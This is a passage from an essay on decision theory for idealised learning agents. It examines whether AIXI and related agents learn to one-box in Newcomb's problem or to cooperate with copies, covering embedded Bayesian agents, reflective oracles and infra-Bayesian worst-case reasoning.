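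Leaving the link out altogether does make a difference, even to what an agent would want to become. In another exchange under *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a commenter describes a game with a $150 entry fee. The player writes a program that outputs "give" or "keep", the program plays the token trade against itself, and the player collects the winnings of one of the two instances. An ordinary CDT agent would pay the fee and write "give", because its program causes both moves, and it would make a $50 profit. If the same agent had to play against its own clone, it would keep its token and collect $100, a loss of $50 after the fee.

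Soares concludes that such an agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with its copies. But it would do so only for games that begin after the rewriting. If someone had already copied its code, the rewriting could not affect that copy, so the agent would see no reason to give its token to that copy. An agent whose graph already included the link would give its token to both old and new copies, and would not need to rewrite itself for the token trade.

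Even a correct world-model does not lead the agent to cooperate in every case where followers of FDT and UDT want it to. In the counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that always pays averages $450 per toss (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), and one that never pays averages nothing.

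Suppose the coin has landed tails. Even if the agent has a perfect graph, which links its procedure to the prediction exactly as FDT requires, the agent can see the result and knows that paying would cost $100 and bring in nothing. The participant who proposed extending CDT with links between identical computations found that an agent following his extended theory would not pay, and he was inclined to regard payment as simply a loss. An agent that pays must give weight to a coin result it knows did not happen, and that requires a different rule of choice.

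## Can an agent that treats its actions as outside inputs learn of the link?

An agent can learn of a link between its choice and a prediction only if its hypothesis space contains worlds with that link. AIXI, an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a good test case because its hypothesis space includes every environment that a computer program could produce. Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power, but its definition is exact enough that we can work out much of what it could learn.

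AIXI interacts with its environment in rounds. In each round it performs an act, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI doesn't know which program runs the environment, so it considers all of them and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 100-bit program therefore has 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. AIXI drops any program that would have returned different percepts from those it has received. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule in one line, which is easier to read as two:

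```
W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1…o_m r_m

a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) (r_k + … + r_m) × W
```

The current round is k and the last is m. In round i, the act is a_i, the observation is o_i and the reward is r_i. q is an environment program and ℓ(q) is its length. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and U(q, a_1…a_m) is its output when it runs q on those acts. W is therefore the total weight of the programs that would output exactly those observations and rewards given those acts. Each Σ in the second line sums over everything the environment might return in a round. Each max picks the best act for a later round, given what has happened by then, and argmax picks the current act that leads to the highest total.

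The programs take AIXI's actions as given, so they don't have to model how those actions are produced. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Hoang points out that this framework excludes environments that exploit the agent's uncertainty about its own decision. Hoang's predictor does this, and any real-world system that can analyse the agent might too.

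For Newcomb's problem, three kinds of program matter:

| Contents of the opaque box | One box pays | Both boxes pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Always empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Follow the act | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Let d be the share of the total weight held by programs of the last kind. A full box is more probable given taking one box than given taking both, and the difference is d. So in a single game AIXI takes one box if d is above the usual threshold of 0.001. It doesn't matter how the remaining weight is split between "always full" and "always empty".

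### The argument of 2014

Readers of Soares's posts on decision theory argued in 2014 over whether d could get that high. Those who expected AIXI to take one box reasoned that once it has enough evidence that it faces Newcomb's problem, programs in which the contents match the act must outweigh the others, since otherwise the evidence would not have been enough. Building the match into a program adds a fixed number of bits, so a fixed amount of evidence should offset the added length.

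They also described ways to write such a program without sending anything back in time. It could assume an act in advance, fill the box accordingly, and stop running if the agent did something else. It could simulate one history with a full box and another with an empty one, then discard the one that didn't match the agent's act. Or it could treat the world as a set of constraints and solve them only after reading the act.

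The main opponent of this view thought that AIXI would take both boxes because it cannot represent the true explanation, that its own formula determines both its act and the prediction. AIXI tries both acts in every program, including those where the predictor has already filled the box. In each of those, taking both pays $1,000 more. A program in which the contents depend on the act would have to make an exception for AIXI, since the predictor forecasts everyone else by ordinary means. That exception would make the program longer without explaining anything AIXI has seen. The predictor can foresee all this, so it leaves the box empty. On the opponent's account, learning more physics makes the problem worse, because AIXI's leading programs then look more like physics and leave less room for exceptions.

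The opponent made the same objection to the program that stops running. A version without the stopping condition is shorter and predicts the same percepts whenever the forecast is correct, so no correct forecast could favour the longer version.

Neither side worked out how large the penalty would be. A program in which the box's contents follow the act can be up to nine bits longer than its rival and still have more than a thousandth of the rival's weight, which is enough for AIXI to take one box without further evidence. Evidence can offset the penalty only through bits that the competing programs predict differently. One supporter of one-boxing estimated the penalty at under a hundred bits and thought AIXI could gather that much from a webcam in a fraction of a second, but most of what a webcam shows has nothing to do with the box.

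### Do the programs take acts as inputs?

The two sides also disagreed about how AIXI works. One supporter of one-boxing described its programs as taking no input and outputting a whole history of acts and percepts. On this account, after enough evidence, most programs that continue with one-boxing show a full box, and most that continue with two-boxing show an empty one. The expected payoff is then about $1,000,000 for taking one box and about $1,000 for taking both.

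*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) instead defines the programs as taking acts as inputs. In each round the agent writes its act, the environment program reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. The supporter accepted this when the opponent quoted the definition, but didn't think it affected the argument.

I think it matters whether the programs output the agent's acts or take them as inputs. If they output the acts, taking one box rules out every program that would have output two-boxing. The act is then evidence about which program is running, as in EDT, and a program in which one cause determines both the act and the prediction can favour one-boxing. This reasoning suits an agent that also predicts its own actions, such as the variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter analyse. But AIXI itself keeps the same programs in the calculation whichever act it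 considers, so only programs in which the box's contents depend on the act can give it a reason to take one box.

The definition allows such programs, because a percept may depend on the act of the same round and on earlier acts, though not on later ones. In Newcomb's problem the agent opens the opaque box after choosing, so what it finds is part of the percept that follows the act. A program only has to produce the right percepts, so it can leave the box's contents undecided until it reads the act, even though the predictor filled the box earlier. AIXI can therefore represent the link, but in a form that resembles the causal graph in which the choice causes the prediction.

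### How many rounds would it take?

Suppose AIXI plays repeatedly against a reliable predictor, and the program in which the box's contents depend on AIXI's act is 20 bits longer than its simplest rival. What AIXI learns depends on what the rival predicts.

The easiest rival program to rule out treats the contents as a coin flip. AIXI's programs are deterministic, so such a program must list the contents round by round, which adds one bit to its length each time. Each round in which the contents match the act therefore doubles the linked program's weight relative to this rival, and after 20 rounds the two have equal weight. If these were the only candidates, AIXI would start taking one box after 11 rounds, when d passes 0.001. In the token trade against a copy, it would need 21 rounds before giving its token, because the link must have more than half the weight.

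"Always empty" is harder to rule out. If AIXI takes both boxes every time and the predictor foresees it, the box is empty every time. Both programs predict this perfectly, so their relative weights never change, however many rounds AIXI plays. A single round of one-boxing would rule out "always empty", because the box would be full.

Whether AIXI tries taking one box depends on how many rounds remain, because its formula includes what it could gain later from what it learns now. If the box is always empty, taking one box once costs $1,000. If the contents follow the act, AIXI gains $999,000 in that round and in every later one. With a 20-bit penalty, d is about one in a million, so the experiment is worthwhile if at least 1,050 rounds remain. This calculation includes only two programs, but AIXI would also have to consider others, including some in which taking one box leads to a disaster.

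Experiments can't help AIXI if it plays the game only once. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads either to reward in every later round or to none. The right first action in one environment is wrong in the other, so no agent can do well in both. A commenter in the 2014 debate similarly thought that nobody should expect a learning algorithm to do better than a coin toss on a problem it encounters only once.

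Even a long and varied record may not be enough for AIXI to learn of the link. In an example from the debate, AIXI lives in a house and plays many times. Sometimes it wants the money, and sometimes it doesn't, because it fears burglars or a charge of money laundering. The contents match its choice every time, which rules out "always empty" and makes the coin flip very unlikely. But another program could also get every round right by predicting AIXI's choice from its situation and filling the box before reading the act. This program differs from the linked one only in what would have happened if AIXI had chosen otherwise, which AIXI never sees.

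The record fits both programs equally well, so AIXI favors the shorter one. The linked program reads the act from its input, which adds no length, while the other program needs a model of how AIXI chooses. The easier AIXI is to predict, the shorter that model can be, and the more likely AIXI is to take both boxes. AIXI could try to test the programs against each other by flipping a coin to choose its act after the predictor has filled the box. With an ordinary predictor, however, the act would no longer reliably match the prediction, which would be evidence against the linked program.

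### Can it learn from other players or from the code?

The opponent in the 2014 debate proposed giving AIXI evidence before it plays. AIXI watches the predictor play with 1,000 other agents. It sees the predictor fill each box before the player chooses, and every prediction is right. AIXI's own boxes stand in full view throughout, and nobody touches them.

After watching other players play 1,000 games, AIXI would learn that predictions and choices are linked. A program that treated them as unrelated could need about 2,000 bits to describe the 1,000 predictions and 1,000 choices, while one that linked them would need about 1,000. Both sides agreed that AIXI would learn this, but it doesn't follow that it should take one box. AIXI receives the other players' choices as observations, not as its own acts. It sees each box filled before the player chooses, so the program has to produce the contents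 first, from facts about the player. If the program treats AIXI's own game the same way, the contents are already fixed when AIXI acts. A program that made the contents depend on AIXI's act would need an extra rule for that game, and none of the 1,000 games supports one.

If AIXI saw the contents only after each player had chosen, a program could fill every box, including AIXI's, to match the player's choice, with no exceptions. AIXI would still need some reason to expect its own game to work like the others. One commenter said that watching a predictor forecast simple programs, whose code anyone could run, would be far from showing that it could forecast a human decision. AIXI differs from the players it can watch even more than a human differs from those programs, because no computable player can do exactly what AIXI does.

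Reading the predictor's code isn't a good substitute for playing either. If the code fills the box after reading the act, AIXI learns the link at once, but the code isn't predicting anything. A predictor would reason about what AIXI will do from a description of AIXI and its past percepts. AIXI can run that code to work out the forecast, much like the player who simulates her predictor. It then knows what is in the box and takes both boxes.

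An FDT agent that read the same code would notice that the forecast depended on its own procedure. AIXI might also find its formula in the code. But in the programs AIXI uses to model the world, its action is an input, and nothing requires that input to equal the formula's output. A commenter added that AIXI might discover that the predictor was about to mispredict its choice, since a computable predictor can only approximate AIXI. If the predictor had wrongly filled the box, taking both boxes would then pay $1,001,000.

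### Why transparent boxes are harder

When the boxes are transparent, AIXI sees their contents before it acts. A program must produce that percept before it reads the act, so no permitted program can make what AIXI has already seen depend on what it does next. If this is AIXI's last game, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in every program that keeps running. Only programs that would stop running if AIXI took both boxes count against doing so, because the formula gives no reward for percepts that a program never produces.

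Over many games, AIXI could learn a substitute for the link. One of the programs AIXI considers may fill the box whenever AIXI left the $1,000 behind in the previous game. If the predictor's behaviour fits this pattern, AIXI has a reason to take one box in every game except the last. It would be treating the predictor as something that responds to reputation. But an accurate predictor would make this pattern hard to learn. An agent disposed to take both boxes would hardly ever see a full one, so it would have few chances to show that it could leave the $1,000 behind.

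### Arms that move in unison

A commenter in another discussion imagined several copies of AIXI, each connected to its own robot arm and watching all the arms move in unison. Suppose there are four copies and every camera shows the same picture. The copies use the same formula and receive the same percepts, so they always act alike. After 100 up-or-down movements, a program that treated the other three arms as independent would need 300 bits to describe them. A program in which all four arms follow the same input would need only a few extra bits, so each copy learns that it controls every arm.

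Each copy is wrong about the wiring, but its predictions never fail because it never acts differently from the others. If two of these copies played the token trade and extended the same pattern to their tokens, each would expect the other's token to follow its own act. Both would give their tokens, as FDT recommends, and each would receive $200, even though neither would have a concept of a copy.

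This depends on a shared history. Two new copies meeting for the first time would have no matching movements to learn from, even if each could read the other's code. If the cameras began to show different pictures, the copies might stop acting alike. A copy that believed it controlled all the arms would discover this only when one arm moved differently from the others.

### An agent that cannot find itself

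The copies in the arms example think they control too much. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how an approximation of AIXI could conclude that it controls nothing. The agent runs on an ordinary computer in an indestructible box, with one wire going in and another coming out. The universe outside follows simple laws that the agent can infer. Two programs then predict everything it receives:

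- **Model 1:** The world follows physical law, except that the agent's acts set the voltage on the output wire.
- **Model 2:** The world follows physical law everywhere, including inside the agent's computer, and ignores the acts that the program receives as input.

The predictions agree because the computer physically produces the same voltages that the agent chooses. But Model 1 has to specify where and when the acts enter the world, which Christiano supposes takes about 10,000 bits, so Model 2 gets almost all the weight. The agent can describe the machine in the box and predict what it will do, but Model 2 does not identify that machine's output with the agent's own choice.

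In Model 2 every act leads to the same reward, so the model can't affect what the agent does. Less likely programs then decide its behaviour. In Christiano's deliberately silly example, a program ignores the agent's acts unless the agent outputs a particular string of 19 digits, which earns a large reward. The agent would try the string, get nothing, and move on to a program that rewards a different string. One reader replied that for every program that predicts a reward, another of about the same length predicts a loss, so their effects should cancel. Christiano had already called it outlandishly unlikely that the effects of all such programs would cancel.

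A later reply was that AIXI's acts add nothing to a model's length, because they are inputs that no program has to generate. That is true, but Model 1 still needs the 10,000 bits that describe where the acts enter the world. Taking the acts as inputs is an advantage only if physical law can't reproduce them with few extra bits. It can't for the exact AIXI, since no program can compute what AIXI does, but it can for an approximation running on a real computer.

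Christiano suggests that Model 1 might remain plausible to an approximation, because an approximation can't simulate a universe that contains itself. It can therefore check only a few of Model 2's predictions about the output wire, while it can check nearly all of Model 1's. But if the agent can watch its own circuits, it can see what produces the voltages, and most of Model 1's advantage disappears.

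The same reasoning complicates the case for two-boxing in the 2014 debate. A program in which AIXI's act moves its hand but doesn't affect the box's contents already makes one exception to physical law, at the hand, so it isn't the simplest program available. If AIXI always relied on the shortest program, it would conclude that its act didn't move its hand either. Every program that affects AIXI's choice gives the act some influence, so the question is where in the world that influence begins.

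One reader of Christiano's post described a program in which the agent's action enters further back, as the output of the agent's code. The program contains a description of the world, including that code, and works out what reward would follow if the code had a given output. If a predictor in that world ran the code, its forecast would change with the action. An agent that relied on this program would behave like a follower of UDT, and no percept would count against the program, because it predicts the agent's actual percepts correctly. Christiano doubted that training could ever make the agent believe this program. Model 2 makes the same predictions, and programs only slightly longer than Model 2 would still determine what the agent did.

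## What changes when the agent also predicts its own actions?

The programs AIXI uses as hypotheses take its acts as inputs. An agent could instead use hypotheses that predict its whole history, including both its acts and its observations. After acting, the agent can drop every hypothesis that predicted a different act.

Suppose an agent in the token trade gives probability 0.4 to the other player running the same procedure as itself, and 0.6 to the other player being independent. The agent hasn't decided yet and thinks it is equally likely to give or keep. It thinks an independent player is also equally likely to do either. The same-procedure hypothesis therefore splits into two cases, one where the shared procedure gives and one where it keeps.

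| | Before acting | If the agent gives | If the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared procedure gives** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Shared procedure keeps** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Independent player** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Probability that the other player gives** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The agent's act is evidence about what a copy would do, but not about whether the other player is a copy, so the probability of a copy stays at 0.4. If the agent gives, a copy certainly gives and an independent player gives half the time, so the probability of a match is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This is below the 0.75 that EDT requires for giving, so the agent keeps its token, expecting $160 instead of the $140 it would expect from giving.

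Now suppose both players keep and then play again. A copy was certain to match and an independent player had an even chance, so the probability that the other player is a copy rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57. The probability of a match is now about 0.79. Giving is worth $157 and keeping is worth $143, so this time the agent gives. It has learned from one matching move that its choice is informative about the other player's.

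An agent that follows CDT can hold the same hypotheses and still keep its token. CDT treats the act as an intervention, which leaves the weights in the first column unchanged, so the other player gives with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, and keeping is worth $100 more. The wider hypothesis space lets the agent represent and learn about the link between the two players' choices, but the decision rule still determines whether the act it is considering counts as evidence.

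### Agents that discover they are alike

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. Its "embedded Bayesian agent" assigns prior probabilities to universes, each of which is a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and percepts. A universe therefore includes a policy for the agent as well as an environment. In each round, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, conditional on performing it, and then updates its probabilities on both the action and the percept that follows.

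They considered the causal alternative but chose conditioning for two reasons. It allows new forms of cooperation, and it suits machine-learning models that predict sequences, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. Neither reason would persuade a committed two-boxer, who thinks cooperating with a copy is a mistake and convenience is irrelevant.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent behaves like an ordinary one if its prior treats its policy and its environment as independent. Any difference in behaviour must therefore come from correlations between the two in the prior. Their main example shows how strong these correlations have to be. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs of the token trade in units of $100, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives prior probability α to the other having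 the same policy as itself, and 1 − α to the two policies being independent draws from the same pool of deterministic policies.

Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would have kept in every round so far, given that the other player also kept. After a run of mutual keeping:

1. If the players share a policy, only one draw had to produce the run, so this hypothesis has weight α × m.
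2. If their policies are independent, two draws had to produce it, so this hypothesis has weight (1 − α) × m².
3. The probability that they share a policy is therefore α/(α + (1 − α)m).
4. As with any copy in the token trade, the agent gives once this probability passes one half. That happens when α is greater than m/(1 + m).

Before the first round m is 1, so an agent with α above one half gives at once. An agent with α = 0.1 keeps until m falls below 1/9. Suppose that 5% of the pool never stops keeping and that half of the other remaining policies drop out in each round. Then m is about 0.17 after three rounds and about 0.11, just under 1/9, after four. Two agents with α = 0.1 therefore both keep four times and give from the fifth round onwards. If 20% of the pool never stopped keeping, m could not fall below 0.2, so the required α could not fall below 1/6 and these two agents would keep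 forever.

The agents match throughout because they have the same prior and break ties in the same way. They don't know this at the start, and neither reads the other's code. But a machine that keeps four times and gives from then on would produce the same record. The agent would give to this machine too, collecting $200 a round instead of the $300 it could get by keeping. It would never find this out, because it never keeps again.

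### What counts as an equilibrium between such agents?

The agent facing the machine is right about everything that happens, and its only mistake is about what would have happened if it had kept. Meulemans and colleagues allow for this kind of mistake in their "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' actions vary with its own. Those beliefs must correctly predict the actual course of play. The definition places no other restriction on what an agent believes about moves that nobody makes.

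The stricter concept, the "embedded equilibrium", requires everyone to evaluate such moves using the same distribution over the universes that the situation allows. If two agents always give, keeping has probability zero, so an agent can't condition on it and uses the shared distribution instead. If that distribution contains only universes where both players make the same move, an agent that considers keeping will conclude that the other player would keep too. Mutual giving is then an embedded equilibrium. It is never a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept, in which an agent considers changing its own policy while everyone else's stays fixed.

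The result depends on the shared distribution. If the distribution made the players independent, a player would learn nothing about the other by considering a change, and only mutual keeping would remain an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues say that nature or a designer may impose the relations between agents, for example through genetic kinship or by having a program play against itself. That is reasonable when everyone knows the agents' origin. But an agent that has merely found a similar system still has to work out which distribution applies, and the equilibrium concept takes that distribution as given.

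They also prove that embedded agents approach these equilibria under certain assumptions. The agents play an infinitely repeated game and see each other's moves. Each agent's prior must give nonzero probability to the universe it actually inhabits, including its own policy (a "grain of truth"). It must also give nonzero probability to every finite history, so that the agent can condition on any act. The agents' beliefs and policies then come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agents all have the same prior, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

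The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, since agents that keep forever also satisfy it. It guarantees even less when agents can't observe everything or don't know how their rewards arise, because any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs. For instance, an agent that believes any departure from its current policy would bring disaster never departs, so it never learns otherwise. Predicting its own actions can make this worse, because the agent may treat a departure as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

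An agent that treats its acts as inputs can also learn to give. Meulemans and colleagues show this with an agent that considers an environment which copies its move. If the agent gives this environment the same prior weight α, it starts giving at the same threshold as before. It falsely believes that its move causes the other player's, while the embedded agent believes that its move is evidence of a shared policy. They argue that a large α is easier to justify for the embedded agent, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents. I don't find this contrast convincing in such a small game, since "return the same move" is a very short program. I find it more convincing in a world with ordinary physics, where an environment that copies the agent's move needs a special exception to the physical laws and a second instance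 of the agent doesn't.

Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and an environment consists of another player with that policy plus 200 bits of surroundings. Describing the policy and the environment separately takes 2,200 bits, but describing them together takes only about 1,200, because the shared policy needs describing only once. A prior that favours short programs therefore gives the pair about 2^1000 times the weight it would have if the two were independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every prior of this kind contains such correlations, and that there is no limit to how strong they can be. But the theorem describes only the prior, so an agent can't conclude from it that a particular player has a similar policy.

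### What goes wrong with a universal prior over everything?

The theorems about equilibria require a grain of truth, meaning that the prior includes the true hypothesis, but the most obvious prior doesn't include it. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which replaces AIXI's environment programs with programs that output the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and plans by conditioning on its actions. Choosing the best action against every program is harder than anything the programs can compute, so none of them generates the agent's own behaviour. Without the true hypothesis in the prior, the usual guarantee that predictions improve no longer applies.

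An agent that also predicts its own actions can fail to learn even a very simple environment. Suppose that in each round the agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule. Its probability for the next reward keeps falling short of certainty, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because a short program can read the action and return it as the reward.

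A perfect copy looks the same to the agent as this environment, because the other player always makes the same move as the agent. So predicting its own actions, which was supposed to help the agent recognise its copies, can also prevent it from learning that they match.

The result has two limits. First, Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the acts, and no computer program could produce the acts that cause the failure. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such acts itself. Second, the failure depends on the fact that the predictor's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to one, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the acts. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

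The two papers' conclusions about joint prediction are compatible, although they sound opposed. Wyeth and Hutter prove that learning can fail when the hypothesis space leaves out the agent, while Meulemans and colleagues prove that it succeeds when the space includes the agent. Wyeth and Hutter also say that an agent with access to a "reflective oracle" avoids the problems they describe, and Meulemans and colleagues use such an oracle to build their hypothesis space.

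### An oracle for questions about itself

Adding a missing agent to the list of hypotheses can leave another one missing. Suppose two agents each consider a list of policies the other might have, and the first agent's best policy isn't on the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, so the second agent's own best policy may change to one that isn't on the first agent's list. Adding that policy changes the first agent's beliefs, and so on. Each agent needs a list that already contains the other agent's best policy, given the list the other agent has.

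Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in 2015. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle while it runs. So two agents can ask it about each other, even though each agent's behaviour depends on the answers.

Questions like these threaten to produce a paradox. Consider a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite:

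1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong.
2. If it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so that answer is wrong too.
3. If it answers yes or no at random with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

In the last case, the true probability equals the threshold, and the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently. No ordinary program can compute the answers, but for at least one reflective oracle, a program can approximate them by revising its guesses indefinitely.

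An agent with such an oracle can consider every program that has access to the oracle, including itself. Its prior then has a grain of truth even when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Some programs never finish, and the oracle may arbitrarily assign their missing probability to either output. Meulemans and colleagues design a second oracle that leaves the missing probability out and answers questions about the agent's overall predictions instead of about single programs. This design requires every agent to use the same prior and limits how many times each can consult the oracle before each act.

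Both devices require all the agents to consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this builds in some of the consistency between the agents' predictions. A real agent that examines a copy has no shared oracle to consult. It must also reason with limited computing power, and any practical version of the theory would probably lose the grain-of-truth property.

### A reflective agent that decides evidentially

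Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines the oracle with EDT in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. The agent predicts its actions and percepts together and chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its history and that action. It plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions as it would predict anything else.

Predicting its own actions helps an agent that can't always rely on itself. Wyeth gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to such a room, planning each time to behave properly once inside. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it behaves badly there and stay out.

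The same caution can hold the agent back. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent on an island wants to reach the next one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it isn't sure that it will choose to swim, it may never jump in and find out that it would have. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent that trusts itself enough will act almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed planning depth can forever fail to settle on the best policy, even when its prior has a grain of truth.

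Wyeth also finds that, with a reflective oracle, using one prior over whole histories instead of separate priors over the agent's policy and its environment changes the predicted probability of any history by at most a constant factor. This is compatible with the claim that correlations in the prior can be as strong as you like, because individual pairs of policy and environment can have very different weights under the two priors while the overall predictions stay within a constant factor. Such a factor hardly matters over a long history, but in a single token trade it could easily move the probability of a copy from 0.4 to 0.6 and so reverse the agent's choice.

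If such an agent read its own source code, it would presumably become almost certain of what it was going to do. It could still condition on the other act, because its prior never gives a finite history probability zero. But as the probability of the other act approaches zero, the agent's beliefs about that act depend on less and less likely hypotheses, similar to those of the agent that associated its best act with damage from cosmic rays. Wyeth leaves open what would happen in this case. He also hasn't studied how the agent plays against copies of itself, and suspects that cooperation would need a specially chosen oracle.

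Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents capture much of what FDT aims for without supposing that a fixed computation gives a different output. This holds when the agent hasn't yet seen the other system's move. In a single game with transparent boxes, an embedded agent that sees the million takes both boxes, like any other follower of EDT. However rich its hypotheses, it evaluates single acts after updating on what it has seen, whereas FDT evaluates policies.

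### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a different way to handle a world too complex for the agent's hypotheses. In this framework, a hypothesis can describe one regularity without giving a probability to everything else.

In the environment where joint AIXI failed, an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to predict its own behaviour to learn that each reward equals the act before it. It can consider a hypothesis consisting of all the probability distributions that fit this rule. The hypothesis makes no prediction about the acts, so no sequence of acts can count against it.

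A set of distributions gives no single expected payoff, so the agent judges each policy by its worst case, the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. It chooses the policy with the highest worst case. If it has several hypotheses, it averages each policy's worst cases across them, weighted by its prior.

Hypotheses may also depend on the agent's policy, so that one set of distributions applies if it would take one box and another if it would take both. This is how predictors enter the theory. An agent could simply write down the link as part of the hypothesis, but Kosoy and Appel also show how to express it with ordinary environments, in which the predictor's forecast is already fixed. They add one rule. If the agent ever does something that the policy written into the environment would not have done, it receives an enormous or infinite reward, which they call Nirvana.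 In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment written for one-boxing** | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| **Environment written for two-boxing** | Nirvana | $1,000 |
| **Worst case** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the worst case would be an empty box for either choice, so it would take both to get the $1,000. The agent never expects to reach Nirvana, since it always assumes the worst. The Nirvana reward only rules out inconsistent combinations of policy and environment.

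This resembles the proposal to delete impossible outcomes from CDT's calculation, which failed when the predictor made even occasional mistakes. Kosoy and Appel's version still works because it removes only mismatches between the agent's policy and the policy written into the environment, not mistaken forecasts. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, each environment includes its 1% error rate, and the worst-case expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

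In the token trade, suppose the agent assigns weight c to the hypothesis that the other player is its copy and the remaining weight to a hypothesis that leaves the other player's move open. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is that the other player keeps. Giving is therefore worth 200c dollars and keeping is worth $100, so the agent gives when c is above one half, which is also EDT's threshold.

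### Which predictors can it handle?

Nirvana works only if a mismatch can come to light. When both boxes are transparent, it may not. Compare two policies that differ only in what the agent does on seeing a full box. The modest policy takes just the million, and the greedy policy takes both boxes. Either policy takes both if the million is missing. With a perfect predictor:

| | Modest policy | Greedy policy |
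|---|---|---|
| **Environment written for the modest policy (box full)** | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| **Environment written for the greedy policy (box empty)** | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Worst case** | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the second environment the agent never sees a full box, so it always acts as the greedy policy would have. The modest policy gains nothing in the worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer it.

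Kosoy and Appel call the condition that fails here "pseudocausality". It requires that if a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, it is also possible under any other policy that acts identically in every situation with positive probability under that distribution. So what happens may depend on what the agent would do in other situations, but only if those situations have some chance of arising. The ordinary Newcomb problem satisfies the condition because the agent always faces the choice on which the forecast depends.

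A small chance of predictor error is enough to restore it for transparent boxes. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the second environment shows a full box in one game out of a hundred. The modest policy would then depart from the greedy one and reach Nirvana. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, that environment is no longer the modest policy's worst case. The policy's worst case becomes $990,010, compared with $11,000 for the greedy policy, the same figures that FDT uses.

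The counterfactual mugging satisfies the condition without any errors, because the coin lands tails half the time. The policy of paying has a worst case of $450, compared with zero for refusing, so the agent pays. It still pays after seeing tails, because infra-Bayesian updating keeps track of the policy's value in the branches that didn't occur. An embedded agent that conditions on tails would refuse.

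### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that always prepares for the worst may give up a great deal. In the stag hunt, a hypothesis that leaves the other hunter's choice open makes hunting the stag worth nothing in the worst case, even if every hunter the agent has met went after the stag. In the theory, however, the worst case covers only what each hypothesis leaves open, and the agent can also hold the hypothesis that other hunters go after the stag, which rules out hunting it alone. Where the agent can recover from its mistakes and has long enough to learn, the aim is for it to do about as well as if it had known from the start which of its hypotheses was true. It may still miss a more specific truth that none of its hypotheses expresses.

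Relying on errors to restore pseudocausality also has drawbacks. If the predictor errs once in a trillion games, the agent would in practice never see the situation that distinguishes the two policies. It can choose the better policy if its hypothesis already includes the predictor, but it has little chance of learning about the predictor from experience. A defender of CDT will also object to what the agent does in MacAskill's Bomb. The predictor's tiny error rate gives the fatal note some chance of appearing, so an infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis includes the predictor will take the box with the bomb, as an FDT agent would, unless it values its life at more than $10²⁶.

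Wyeth finds the approach more promising the more he studies it. He sees it as an attempt to invent algorithms with provably good properties, but doubts that this kind of tinkering can show what an ideal agent would do, since a more capable agent could have tinkered further. This objection matters more to someone asking what it is rational to choose than to someone who wants guarantees about an agent they are going to build.

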